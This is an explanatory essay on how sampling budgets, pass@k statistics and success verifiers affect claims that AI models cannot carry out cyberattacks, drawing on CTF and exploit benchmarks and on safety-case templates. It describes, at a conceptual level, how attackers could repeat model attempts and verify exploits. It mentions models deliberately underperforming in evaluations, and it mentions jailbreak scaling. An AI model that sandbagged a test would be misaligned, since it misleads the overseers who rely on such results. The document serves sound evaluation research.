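# Sampling budgets in claims that an AI model cannot carry out cyberattacks

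## Hacking tests and the claim that a model cannot do something

A sampling budget is the number of attempts an evaluator gives an AI model at a test task and the amount of text, time or money each attempt may use. AI developers and government institutes set these budgets when testing whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. If the model fails most of the tasks, they sometimes conclude that it lacks the ability. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on the budget, because a model that fails a task once may solve it on the next try, and an attacker can keep trying as long as it is worthwhile.

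### How a hacking test works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone read, alter or disrupt things without permission. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding a flaw and exploiting it require different skills. In *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan arranges these skills in four ascending steps: find the vulnerability, reproduce it with an input that triggers it, use it to run unauthorised code on the target, and then reach a goal such as copying data out. A model may manage the lower steps and none of the higher ones, so anyone who claims that a model cannot hack has to say which step they mean.

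Much of the testing uses capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format that comes from human competitions. The organisers build a deliberately vulnerable program or server and hide a secret string, the flag, where only a working exploit should reach it, so obtaining the flag serves as proof of success. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

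A language model by itself only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To let it act, evaluators use a program called a scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes and passes the output back. The model and scaffold together make a language-model agent. In each round of the Cybench agent's loop, the model reads its memory and writes a response containing a command, then the scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the memory. In the original experiments, the loop stopped when the agent submitted an answer or after 15 rounds.

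One Cybench task involves a website that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The agent receives the site's source files and the address of a running copy. The files contain only a dummy flag, so the agent has to get the real one from the running site. If it reads the right files, it finds that one reveals the login details and another has a flawed check of the one-time code. It then writes a request that gets past the check, sends it to the site and reads the flag in the reply. The agent submits this flag to the evaluator's grader, which compares it with the answer key and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't.

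An attempt is one run of a model on a task from a fresh start, which ends when the model succeeds, gives up or reaches a preset limit. A submission is an answer that the agent offers for checking within an attempt. The evaluation in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which used 39 of the Cybench tasks, allowed up to three submissions per attempt, made three separate attempts at each task and averaged the results. The agent could therefore submit up to nine answers per task, but the average still estimates pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks.

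Results in this field often come from a single attempt at each task. Zhang and colleagues gave each of eight models one attempt per task in their main comparison. Yan reports the same rule for ExploitGym, a newer and much harder set of 898 tasks built on real vulnerabilities. The leading model, Claude Mythos, solved 157 of those tasks with one two-hour attempt at each.

### Why one attempt succeeds and the next one fails

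A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software running it samples one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours the most likely tokens. The sampled token is added to the text the model uses to compute probabilities for the next one, so a different token early on can lead to a different command, output and plan.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces how two attempts at the same software repair task diverged. Their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one agent continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The agent that wrote "search" looked inside a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the one that wrote "check" searched the whole directory and solved the task. Both attempts ran at temperature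 zero, where the software should always choose the most likely token. But the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it splits and batches the work, and that can be enough to change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

The same researchers made 60,000 attempts at 500 repair tasks, with ten attempts per task for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent. With five attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 52.9 percent of the tasks and all five times on only 15.5 percent. So the five attempts had mixed results on about 37 percent of the tasks, and all five failed on about 47 percent.

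Chance does not explain every failure. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another, while a different model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. Three runs are few, but the second model's scores look more like a fixed weakness than bad luck. Software repair and expense claims are not hacking, but models sample tokens the same way whatever the task, so hacking agents' results should vary too, though perhaps not by the same amount.

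### From a low score to a claim of inability

An evaluator who has a low test score must still argue from it to a conclusion about risk. One way to do this is with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases. The simplest kind for AI rests on an inability claim, which is the claim that the model cannot do the harmful task even without safeguards. A developer who can defend that claim does not have to show that filters work or that the model behaves well.

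*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an argument that an AI model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Several of the researchers belonged to the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which describes the work as a proof of concept.

Goemans and colleagues start with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into narrower claims. They leave novel kinds of attack to monitoring after release and divide the familiar kinds into risk models, each defined by an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, a technical non-expert, say a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure such as the water supply. The developer has to show that the model does not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice (one to three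 years of professional experience) or higher. They recommend that developers look at the easiest risk models first, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

Nobody can test attacks on a real water supply, so the next step uses proxy tasks instead, with one set of CTF tasks for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. Each set has threshold scores, ideally based on experiments that measure how well people at each skill level do without the model. The evaluation result is at the bottom of the argument, for instance that the agent scored below the apprentice threshold. If the tasks resemble the real work and the thresholds separate the skill levels, a low score supports the claim at the top.

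The result comes with a side-claim that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the model's best performance. It can fall short because the evaluators do too little, or because the model deliberately underperforms, a possibility that Goemans and colleagues treated as hypothetical. Elicitation must be more thorough when the risk model assumes a more sophisticated attacker. Goemans and colleagues list prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolding, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) as parts of thorough elicitation. Evaluators should revise all of these on practice tasks over several rounds, until no spurious failures remain and more work brings little improvement.

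Neither this account nor the appendix of definitions gives the number of attempts. The appendix does list a "compute budget" among the conditions of a realistic test. It also gives each attacker a sum of money: up to $1,000 and several weeks for the non-expert and the apprentice, $1 million to $10 million for a moderately resourced state, and as much as $1 billion for the best-resourced states. An evaluator could convert those sums into attempts. At an assumed $2 per attempt, for example, the non-expert could afford 500. The template does not include this conversion. It describes rounds of revision that improve the agent, but not how many times the finished agent then tries each task.

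The template does not specify the number of attempts per task, and that number can change the conclusion. Suppose the apprentice threshold is 20 percent of the tasks, and a model solves 12 percent with one attempt at each and 30 percent with twenty. Two evaluators could both follow the template and reach opposite conclusions. Some developers choose a number themselves. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which infers limited hacking ability from low Cybench scores, counts ten attempts per task. Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds to allow for elicitation methods that the evaluators miss. A low enough threshold would allow for extra attempts as well, but to set it, an evaluator needs to know how much those attempts raise the score.

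In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) fault the template for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two. Their broader objection is that safety cases for advanced AI generally rest on tests before release that found no problem, whereas assurance in aerospace comes from engineering decisions throughout development, with testing as one part of it. This matters for sampling budgets because a claim that a model cannot do something depends mostly on tests, so limited testing weakens it more than it would weaken the safety case for a jet engine.

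### The argument from repeated attempts

A firm that uses an agent to process its customers' orders needs it to succeed nearly every time. An attacker may need only one success and can throw the failures away. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, build on this difference when they urge evaluators to allow for attackers who spend computing power on repeated tries. They point to the clear signals of success in security work, the money that attacks can bring in, and the many targets that an attacker can reset and try again. Taken apart, the reasoning has four premises:

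1. The attacker can make many attempts.
2. The attacker can cheaply tell which one worked.
3. Further attempts add successes.
4. Failed attempts cost little and leave the way open.

If all four premises hold, pass@1 understates what the attacker can achieve. A model that solves a task in 5 percent of its attempts looks weak, but fifty independent attempts have a 92 percent chance of including at least one success. However, any of the four premises can fail for a particular task.

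Money and access limit how many attempts an attacker can make. A company that hosts the model might close a suspicious account, but that is a safeguard, and a claim of inability has to hold without safeguards. That leaves the attacker's budget as the limit, and long attempts with an expensive model can use up $1,000 quickly.

Success is easy to recognise in a CTF task because the flag usually has a known format. Wei and colleagues generalise too far when they write that security tasks inherently have perfect verifiers, where a verifier is whatever tells the attacker that an attempt worked. On Yan's ladder, a crash confirms that an input triggers the vulnerability, but not that anyone can turn the crash into control of the machine. An attacker who cannot tell which of fifty results is the good one has to examine them all.

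More attempts do not always bring more successes. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts instead of one, with the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved seven of 40 tasks, up from five, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at seven. Both models date from 2024, and a difference of two tasks is small. Still, a model will never solve a task that is wholly beyond it, however often the attacker tries, and Wei and colleagues found on three sets of CTF tasks that the gains shrink as the number of attempts grows.

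The consequences of a failed attempt depend on the target. A program that the attacker has copied to a private machine is resettable, so every attempt starts from the same state, and the program's owner notices nothing. Failed attempts on a live target can prevent later ones, since a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords and a website may block the address a failed attack came from. For such cases, Wei and colleagues allow the attacker a single attempt, which makes pass@1 the right measure unless the attacker can first build a copy of the target and practise on it.

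## Measuring success over one attempt and over many

Suppose an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, where p varies by agent and by task. Evaluators can combine these success rates in several ways, and the right one depends on whether the user needs the agent to work once or every time.

### What each measure counts

Pass@1, the average of p over the tasks, predicts how often the agent will succeed for someone who runs it once on each task.

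Pass@k gives credit for a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance over the tasks. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that assuming independence excludes methods in which a model reflects on its failures or repairs its code using error messages from earlier tries. An attacker who feeds the log of one failed attempt into the next may therefore do better than pass@k predicts.

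Verified best-of-k is the probability that someone who makes k attempts gets a working result and knows which attempt produced it. It can never exceed pass@k, because it requires at least one attempt to succeed.

Reliability measures require success in most or all attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a single task with a probability p of success on each attempt, this is p^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts. In three attempts, it has a 42 percent chance of succeeding every time and a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

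The same runs can therefore give very different scores. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks. It succeeded at least once on 26 tasks and all three times on 15. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents, reports pass@3 as a sign of capability and pass^3 as a sign of reliability. Its models' pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as their pass^3 scores.

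*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, also measures reliability, but differently from pass^k. It reports an 80-percent time horizon, which is the task length at which AISI estimates a model would succeed 80 percent of the time, based on the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the self-contained hacking tasks in its suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The 80 percent is an average over tasks of about that length, so the model might solve each of them in four attempts out of five, or always solve four fifths of them and never solve the others.

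A high bar suits AISI's purpose of tracking how much work a model can do unaided. But an attacker could get more from the model than a high bar shows, because a task that the model solves in 30 percent of its attempts falls well below the bar. In AISI's tests on simulated company networks, for example, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the network called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. If 30 percent is the true rate, an attacker who could practise on a copy of that network would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts.

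| Measure | Question it answers | Result for a task with p = 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does a single attempt succeed? | 30 percent |
| pass@5 | How likely is at least one success in five attempts? | 83 percent |
| Verified best-of-5 | How likely is the attacker to get a success and recognise it? | Up to 83 percent, depending on the verifier |
| pass^5 | How likely are all five attempts to succeed? | 0.2 percent |
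| 80-percent time horizon | How long are the tasks on which one attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time? | Falls short of the bar |

Brooker (2026) objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that even dice do well on pass@k. Someone who needs a particular number from a six-sided die has a pass@10 of over 83 percent, and with a 20-sided die the pass@100 is 99.4 percent. The objection is fair for anyone who wants to buy a dependable agent, but an attacker who can tell which attempt succeeded has no reason to care that it took luck. The dice example does show that pass@k means little unless somebody could realistically make k attempts. As Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys*, any model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve everything if it had unlimited attempts.

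### Estimating pass@k from sixteen attempts

Evaluators do not know p and have to estimate it. They could measure pass@12 by making 12 attempts at each task and recording whether any of them succeeded, but that gives a single yes or no per task, which depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, get more out of the same work. They make n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and estimate the task's pass@k as

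1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts the groups of k attempts that can be picked from the n, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. The formula gives the share of groups that contain at least one success.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts at a task. Its estimated pass@1 is 2/16, or 12.5 percent. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 of the 16 attempts, and 91 of these, or 5 percent, contain only failures. The estimated pass@12 is therefore 95 percent.

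A shortcut is to put the observed 12.5 percent in place of p in the earlier formula. This plug-in estimate is 1 − (1 − 0.125)^12, or about 80 percent. It differs from the result of Chen and colleagues' formula because that formula draws twelve of the sixteen attempts without replacement, so each failure drawn raises the share of successes among the attempts left. The plug-in formula draws with replacement and can count the same failure several times.

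It would be a mistake to conclude that the true value is 95 percent. If p really is 12.5 percent, then the true pass@12 is 80 percent, and the plug-in formula happens to be right in this case. The formula of Chen and colleagues is unbiased, which means that its results would average out to the true value if one repeated the whole experiment many times. Any single result can be far off. With a true p of 12.5 percent, sixteen attempts give the following:

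| Successes in 16 attempts | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass@12 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 1 | 27 percent | 75 percent | 54 percent |
| 2 | 29 percent | 95 percent | 80 percent |
| 3 or more | 32 percent | over 99 percent | 92 percent or more |

The unbiased estimates average 80 percent, which is the true value. The plug-in estimates average only 68 percent, because bad luck lowers them more than good luck raises them. Getting one success instead of two lowers the estimate by 26 points, while getting three instead of two raises it by only 12. Chen and colleagues found that some shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. On a suite of a hundred tasks, the chance errors largely cancel, but the bias remains and makes the model look weaker than it is, which undermines a claim of inability.

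Sixteen attempts give a very imprecise estimate of a model's success rate on any one task. If the true success rate is p, the variance of the estimate from N attempts is p(1 − p)/N, a standard result that Milletarì and Kundu (2026) build on in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. For 2 successes in 16, the estimate is 12.5 percent, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from 1.6 to 38 percent, so pass@12 could be anywhere from 17 percent to more than 99 percent.

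Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in a suite's average score into a part that comes from chance within each task and a part that comes from differences between tasks. Extra attempts at each task reduce only the first part, which makes the score on those particular tasks more precise. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about hacking in general also has to account for which tasks happened to be in the suite, and adding more tasks reduces that uncertainty.

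The formula also needs at least k attempts per task. With only sixteen attempts, an evaluator has to predict pass@500 from an assumed pattern of success rates, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on that assumption.

For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, since a higher temperature produces more varied attempts and only one of them has to work. An evaluator who tunes the agent for single attempts and then calculates pass@100 from the results is likely to underestimate the success rate an attacker could reach.

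### Two suites with the same pass@1

Applying the plug-in formula to a whole suite's average can cause the opposite error. Imagine two suites on which an agent has a pass@1 of 10 percent. On the first, it succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at every task, so its pass@20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. On the second, it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@20 and pass@1,000 are both still 10 percent.

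For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when all tasks have the same success rate, because extra attempts add almost nothing on tasks that the agent nearly always solves. If an evaluator knows only that pass@1 is 10 percent, pass@20 could be anywhere from 10 percent, if the agent always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, to 88 percent, if it has a 10 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt.

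The software-repair agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested falls between the extremes. Its average success rate was 34.4 percent. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once and 15.5 percent all five times. If every task had had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, those figures would have been 88 percent and 0.5 percent. So many of the tasks were either easy for this agent or nearly impossible.

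For a claim of inability, the difference between the two imaginary suites matters more than their shared score. An attacker with twenty attempts at each task can complete almost all of the first suite but only a tenth of the second, where more attempts don't help. If evaluators publish the number of successes on each task as well as the average, others can calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts made.

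### Why success grows as a power law

Brown and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affected the share of problems that 2024 models could solve. They allowed up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem in mathematics and competitive programming, and up to 250 per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, solved 0.02 percent of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000.

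Many of the curves had a similar shape. If one takes the negative logarithm of pass@k, which is zero when every task is solved and grows as fewer are, it falls roughly as a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ A · k^(−b)

The constants A and b depend on the model and the suite. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. A power law drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite figures would put pass@10 at about 32 percent and pass@100 at about 50 percent. The success rate would rise faster if all the issues were equally difficult. With a 15.9 percent chance of success per attempt on every issue, twenty attempts would solve 97 percent of them.

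Brown and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not follow it closely on formal mathematics. The Pythia models, which they suspected had been trained on too little code, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

The power law is odd because no single task follows one. Each further attempt multiplies the chance that a task is still unsolved by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for each of 128 mathematics problems and then asked how exponential curves could average to a power law.

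They explain this by the spread of success rates across tasks. For example, Chen and colleagues describe three programming problems that their model solved in 90, 17 and 0.5 percent of its attempts. In ten attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the first problem and would have an 84 percent chance of solving the second, but only a 5 percent chance of solving the third. Even in a hundred attempts, its chance of solving the third would be just 39 percent. As the number of attempts grows, the easier tasks are nearly always solved, so any further gains come from harder and harder ones.

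In k attempts, a model will usually solve tasks with a per-attempt success rate well above 1/k and usually fail on those with a rate well below it. The share of tasks left unsolved therefore depends on how many have success rates between zero and about 1/k. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that share is 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10 percent of the tasks unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1 percent. The share falls more slowly as k grows if success rates are concentrated near zero.

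Schaeffer and colleagues prove this formally. Let f(p) be the density of tasks with success rate p. The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over the tasks, or the integral of (1 − p)^k · f(p). For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If f(p) behaves like C · p^(b − 1) near zero, the integral approaches C · Γ(b) · k^(−b), where the gamma function Γ(b) is a constant for fixed b. When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm nearly equals the unsolved share, so it follows the same power law. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, that a suite that follows the law at large k must have such a density near zero.

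The exponent b strongly affects how much additional attempts help. Ten times as many attempts leave 10 percent of the failures when b is 1, but 63 percent when b is 0.2.

The theory also accounts for an exception. In data on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every prompt in the set eventually worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there were too few near-impossible prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate. If the agent has no chance on some tasks, pass@k levels off below 100 percent. The theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes a smooth density of success probabilities, with no group of tasks at exactly zero.

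An evaluator therefore cannot reuse the value of b from one suite on another. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws turn up partly because benchmark designers deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. The value of b also changes as models improve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found a power law on Chen and colleagues' programming problems too, with a steeper slope for models trained with more computing power. If hacking tasks behave the same way, an allowance for repeated attempts that was estimated from an older model could be too small for its successor.

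### When pass@k is what the attacker gets

Evaluators calculate pass@k with their own grader, which checks all k results and finds a success if there is one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle that knows the tests. An attacker gets the same benefit only if they can also tell which attempt succeeded.

Codex-S, a version of the code-writing model Codex with extra training, solved 37.7 percent of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem and the tests as an oracle to choose between them, it solved 77.5 percent. Choosing the sample with the highest average token log-probability, without the tests, gave a score of 44.5 percent. That kept about 7 of the 40 points gained by sampling more.

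Brown and colleagues found a wider gap in mathematics, where no program could check the answers. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. They then tried to select the correct answer by majority vote and with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. With these methods, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because a wrong answer will be more common.

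Attackers can identify a successful attempt more easily when running the code shows whether it worked. Verified best-of-k equals pass@k if they can make the same check as the grader, as with a captured flag, but is lower if their verifier misses some successes or accepts some failures. An evaluator who cites pass@50 as a measure of what an attacker could achieve assumes that the attacker's check is as good as the grader's, which is more doubtful when the only evidence is a crash report.

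## What running the code can and cannot confirm

How much an attacker can confirm by running the code depends on what the attacker can observe. Google's Project Naptime, an agent for finding vulnerabilities, made "perfect verification" a design principle, but evaluators often have checks that attackers lack.

An attacker can sometimes test an exploit with the same check the evaluator uses to grade it. Yan describes SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each task runs on a local copy of the blockchain, and the agent succeeds if its balance rises by at least 0.1 Ether or BNB, the chains' currencies. Anyone can copy a public blockchain and read a balance, so an attacker can run this check too.

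CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks that ask for an input that triggers a known flaw. The grader accepts an input only if the input crashes the vulnerable version of the program and runs cleanly on the patched version, which rules out crashes unrelated to the flaw. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no patched version to compare and sees only the crash. Once the developers publish a patch, attackers can make the same comparison.

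### Five signals of success

| Signal | What it confirms | How it can mislead | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | The text is a valid program | Exploits that do nothing also compile | Anyone |
| The target program crashes | The input caused a state the program could not handle | The fault may be useless for an attack | Anyone with a copy of the program |
| A memory-error detector reports a fault | The program used memory it should not have | The attacker may be unable to control the fault | Anyone who can rebuild the program |
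| The agent recovers a flag | The agent reached protected data | The agent may have taken a shortcut | The evaluator, or an attacker with a private copy |
| The target grants access | The attack worked on this system | The system may be a decoy, or the access worthless | The attacker, on the live target |

Compiling takes seconds but rules out only code that fails to build. Running an input to see whether the program crashes is usually as quick. A crash may be enough for an attacker who wants to take a service offline, and making a site unresponsive is one of the eight attack goals in CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. An attacker who wants to run their own code on the target still has to find out whether the crash can be exploited to do that.

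A missing crash can also mislead. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The input supplied with the task crashed only a debug build, a version with extra internal checks for developers. On the ordinary build, it produced a harmless error message. With the usual defences switched off, GPT-5.4 still exploited the underlying flaw to run unauthorised code on the ordinary build, but it could not do so once the researchers switched them back on. An attacker who kept only inputs that crashed the ordinary build would have discarded this one.

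### What a memory-error detector adds

Programs written in C and C++ manage their own memory, and many of their serious flaws involve writing past the end of an object or using memory after releasing it. Such an error may corrupt data without any visible effect, or cause a crash much later in an unrelated part of the program. The tool AddressSanitizer stops the program as soon as the error occurs.

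*AddressSanitizer*, the 2012 paper by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues that introduced the tool, explains how the tool does this. For every eight bytes of the program's memory, it keeps one byte of "shadow memory" that records how many of the eight the program may use. The compiler inserts a check of the shadow memory before each read or write. The tool also surrounds every object with a forbidden zone to catch small overruns, and it quarantines released memory so that any further use counts as an error. At the first violation, the program prints the type and location of the error and stops.

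AddressSanitizer made programs 73 percent slower on average in the original tests and increased their memory use 3.4 times. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation now lists a typical slowdown of 2x. Checking an input therefore takes about as long as running the program twice, which is little compared with the hours a model may spend producing the input.

AddressSanitizer rarely raises false alarms. Serebryany and colleagues found several kinds during development and fixed them all. LLVM's documentation claims that the tool "does not produce false alarms", but warns that its checks on certain data containers are prone to them, for instance if the developer has rebuilt only part of the program with the tool. The tool can also miss real errors, since an overrun may land far enough away to fall inside another valid object, and a program may use released memory after that memory has left the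 quarantine. AddressSanitizer detects only memory errors, so it would not detect the flawed check of a one-time code in the Cybench task described earlier.

Attackers can use AddressSanitizer too if they can rebuild the program, which usually requires its source code. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) used it to grade models on 14 vulnerabilities that the organisers of a US government competition had planted in the web server Nginx. Models had to write an input that produced the expected error report. They had three attempts at each vulnerability, with up to five submissions per attempt, because one valid input is enough. OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 13 of the 14.

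Nginx is open source, so an attacker could run the same check. But the researchers also gave each model the files that contained the flaw and the type of error to look for, which an attacker hunting for unknown flaws would not have. However, they patched the other 13 flaws before each task, and finding any of those would also have helped an attacker.

### From a fault to a working attack

Like a crash, an AddressSanitizer report does not show that anyone can take control of the program. The tool also stops the program at the first error, before it can run the attacker's code. Wang and colleagues therefore had to rebuild ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL without it before they could test exploits. Developers do not normally ship software with the tool built in, and LLVM advises against doing so, so an attacker will rarely get such a report from a live target.

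*ExploitBench* (2026) divides the path from a flaw to an attack into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers. The agent's input has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control over memory inside the V8 engine, extend that control beyond the engine, and finally run code of the attacker's choice. Yan reports that most of the eight publicly available models could trigger the flaws, but that none of the eight ran their own code. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, did so for 18 of the 41 flaws. An evaluator who counted triggered flaws would have put most of the public models close to Mythos Preview, even though all eight would have scored zero on working attacks.

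ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a crash into a working exploit. Each task supplies an input that triggers the flaw. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17 percent. All of the experiments together, which covered seven models and included some six-hour runs, produced exploits for 239 vulnerabilities, or 27 percent. The share that a skilled attacker could exploit is unknown, because Wang and colleagues do not have a reference exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

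When the solved tasks were repeated with standard defences enabled, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. So an exploit that works on an unprotected copy may fail on a protected target. The attacker can check this by running the exploit on a copy with the same defences.

Asking the model whether a flaw is exploitable is a poor substitute for running the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging that a flaw was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 succeeded 7 times, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, kept trying for longer and succeeded 15 times.

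### What replaces the flag in a real attack

Checking a flag takes almost no effort, but a flag exists only if an evaluator put it there. A real target, such as a water company's control system, does not contain one.

An attacker with a private copy of the target can plant their own flag, a secret file, then let the model attack the copy as often as they like and keep the attempt that returns the file's contents. This takes some work to set up, but the attacker can then check attempts as well as the evaluator can. The method works best for software that anyone can download. A company's internal network is much harder to copy because it has its own accounts and settings.

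An exploit that works on the copy may not work on the real system, and the attacker can find out only by using it there. Wang and colleagues point out that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can behave so differently across versions and configurations that an exploit has to be tailored to each build.

On the live target, the attacker has to judge from the effects whether an attack worked. CVE-Bench's goals include some of these effects, such as logging in as an administrator, reading files or changing the database. They are strong evidence, since achieving them was the point of the attack. But each check requires contact with the system, which its owner may notice, and the attacker can still be wrong. The account they gained may have few rights, or the system may be a decoy set up to watch intruders.

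A grader can also be stricter than an attacker would be. Wang and colleagues count a captured flag as a success only if the agent exploited the vulnerability named in the task. An agent that gets in through another flaw, or by copying a known public exploit, fails. This makes a large difference to the best models:

| Model | Flags captured | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
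| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |

The rule makes sense for comparing models or learning how severe a particular flaw is. But an attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the flag count is more relevant to a claim of inability, and it puts GPT-5.5 at 23 percent of the tasks instead of 13. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the programs are old versions whose other flaws the models may already know about, and an up-to-date target would have patches for those.

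A failed attempt can still be useful. In one HonestCyberEval task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet targeted the right part of the server but never made its input long enough, and the grader recorded a plain failure. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that a developer, or a program that tries many variations of an input, could build on such near misses. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that skilled attackers could finish an exploit that the agent had only begun. A data analyst with no hacking experience probably could not. How much can be inferred about the risk from a recorded failure therefore depends on the attacker in the risk model.

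### How many accepted attempts are real

Even a verifier that rarely errs can mislead when real successes are rare. Let p be the agent's success rate and f the false-accept rate, which is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts. Assume that the verifier also accepts every real success. Then a share p of all attempts are real successes, and a share (1 − p)f are failures that the verifier accepts. The share of accepted attempts that are real is

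p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 1 percent of attempts succeed, 10,000 attempts contain 100 successes and 9,900 failures. A verifier that accepts every success and 1 percent of failures accepts 199 attempts, of which only 100, about 50 percent, are successes. If it accepts 0.1 percent of failures instead, it accepts about ten of them, and 91 percent of the accepted attempts are successes.

| Success rate p | f = 10 percent | f = 1 percent | f = 0.1 percent |
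|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 53 percent real | 92 percent real | 99 percent real |
| 1 percent | 9 percent real | 50 percent real | 91 percent real |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent real | 9 percent real | 50 percent real |

Most of the accepted attempts are real only if f is lower than p. This condition is hardest to meet for weak models and difficult tasks, where p is tiny. Those are also the cases where an attacker most needs repeated attempts.

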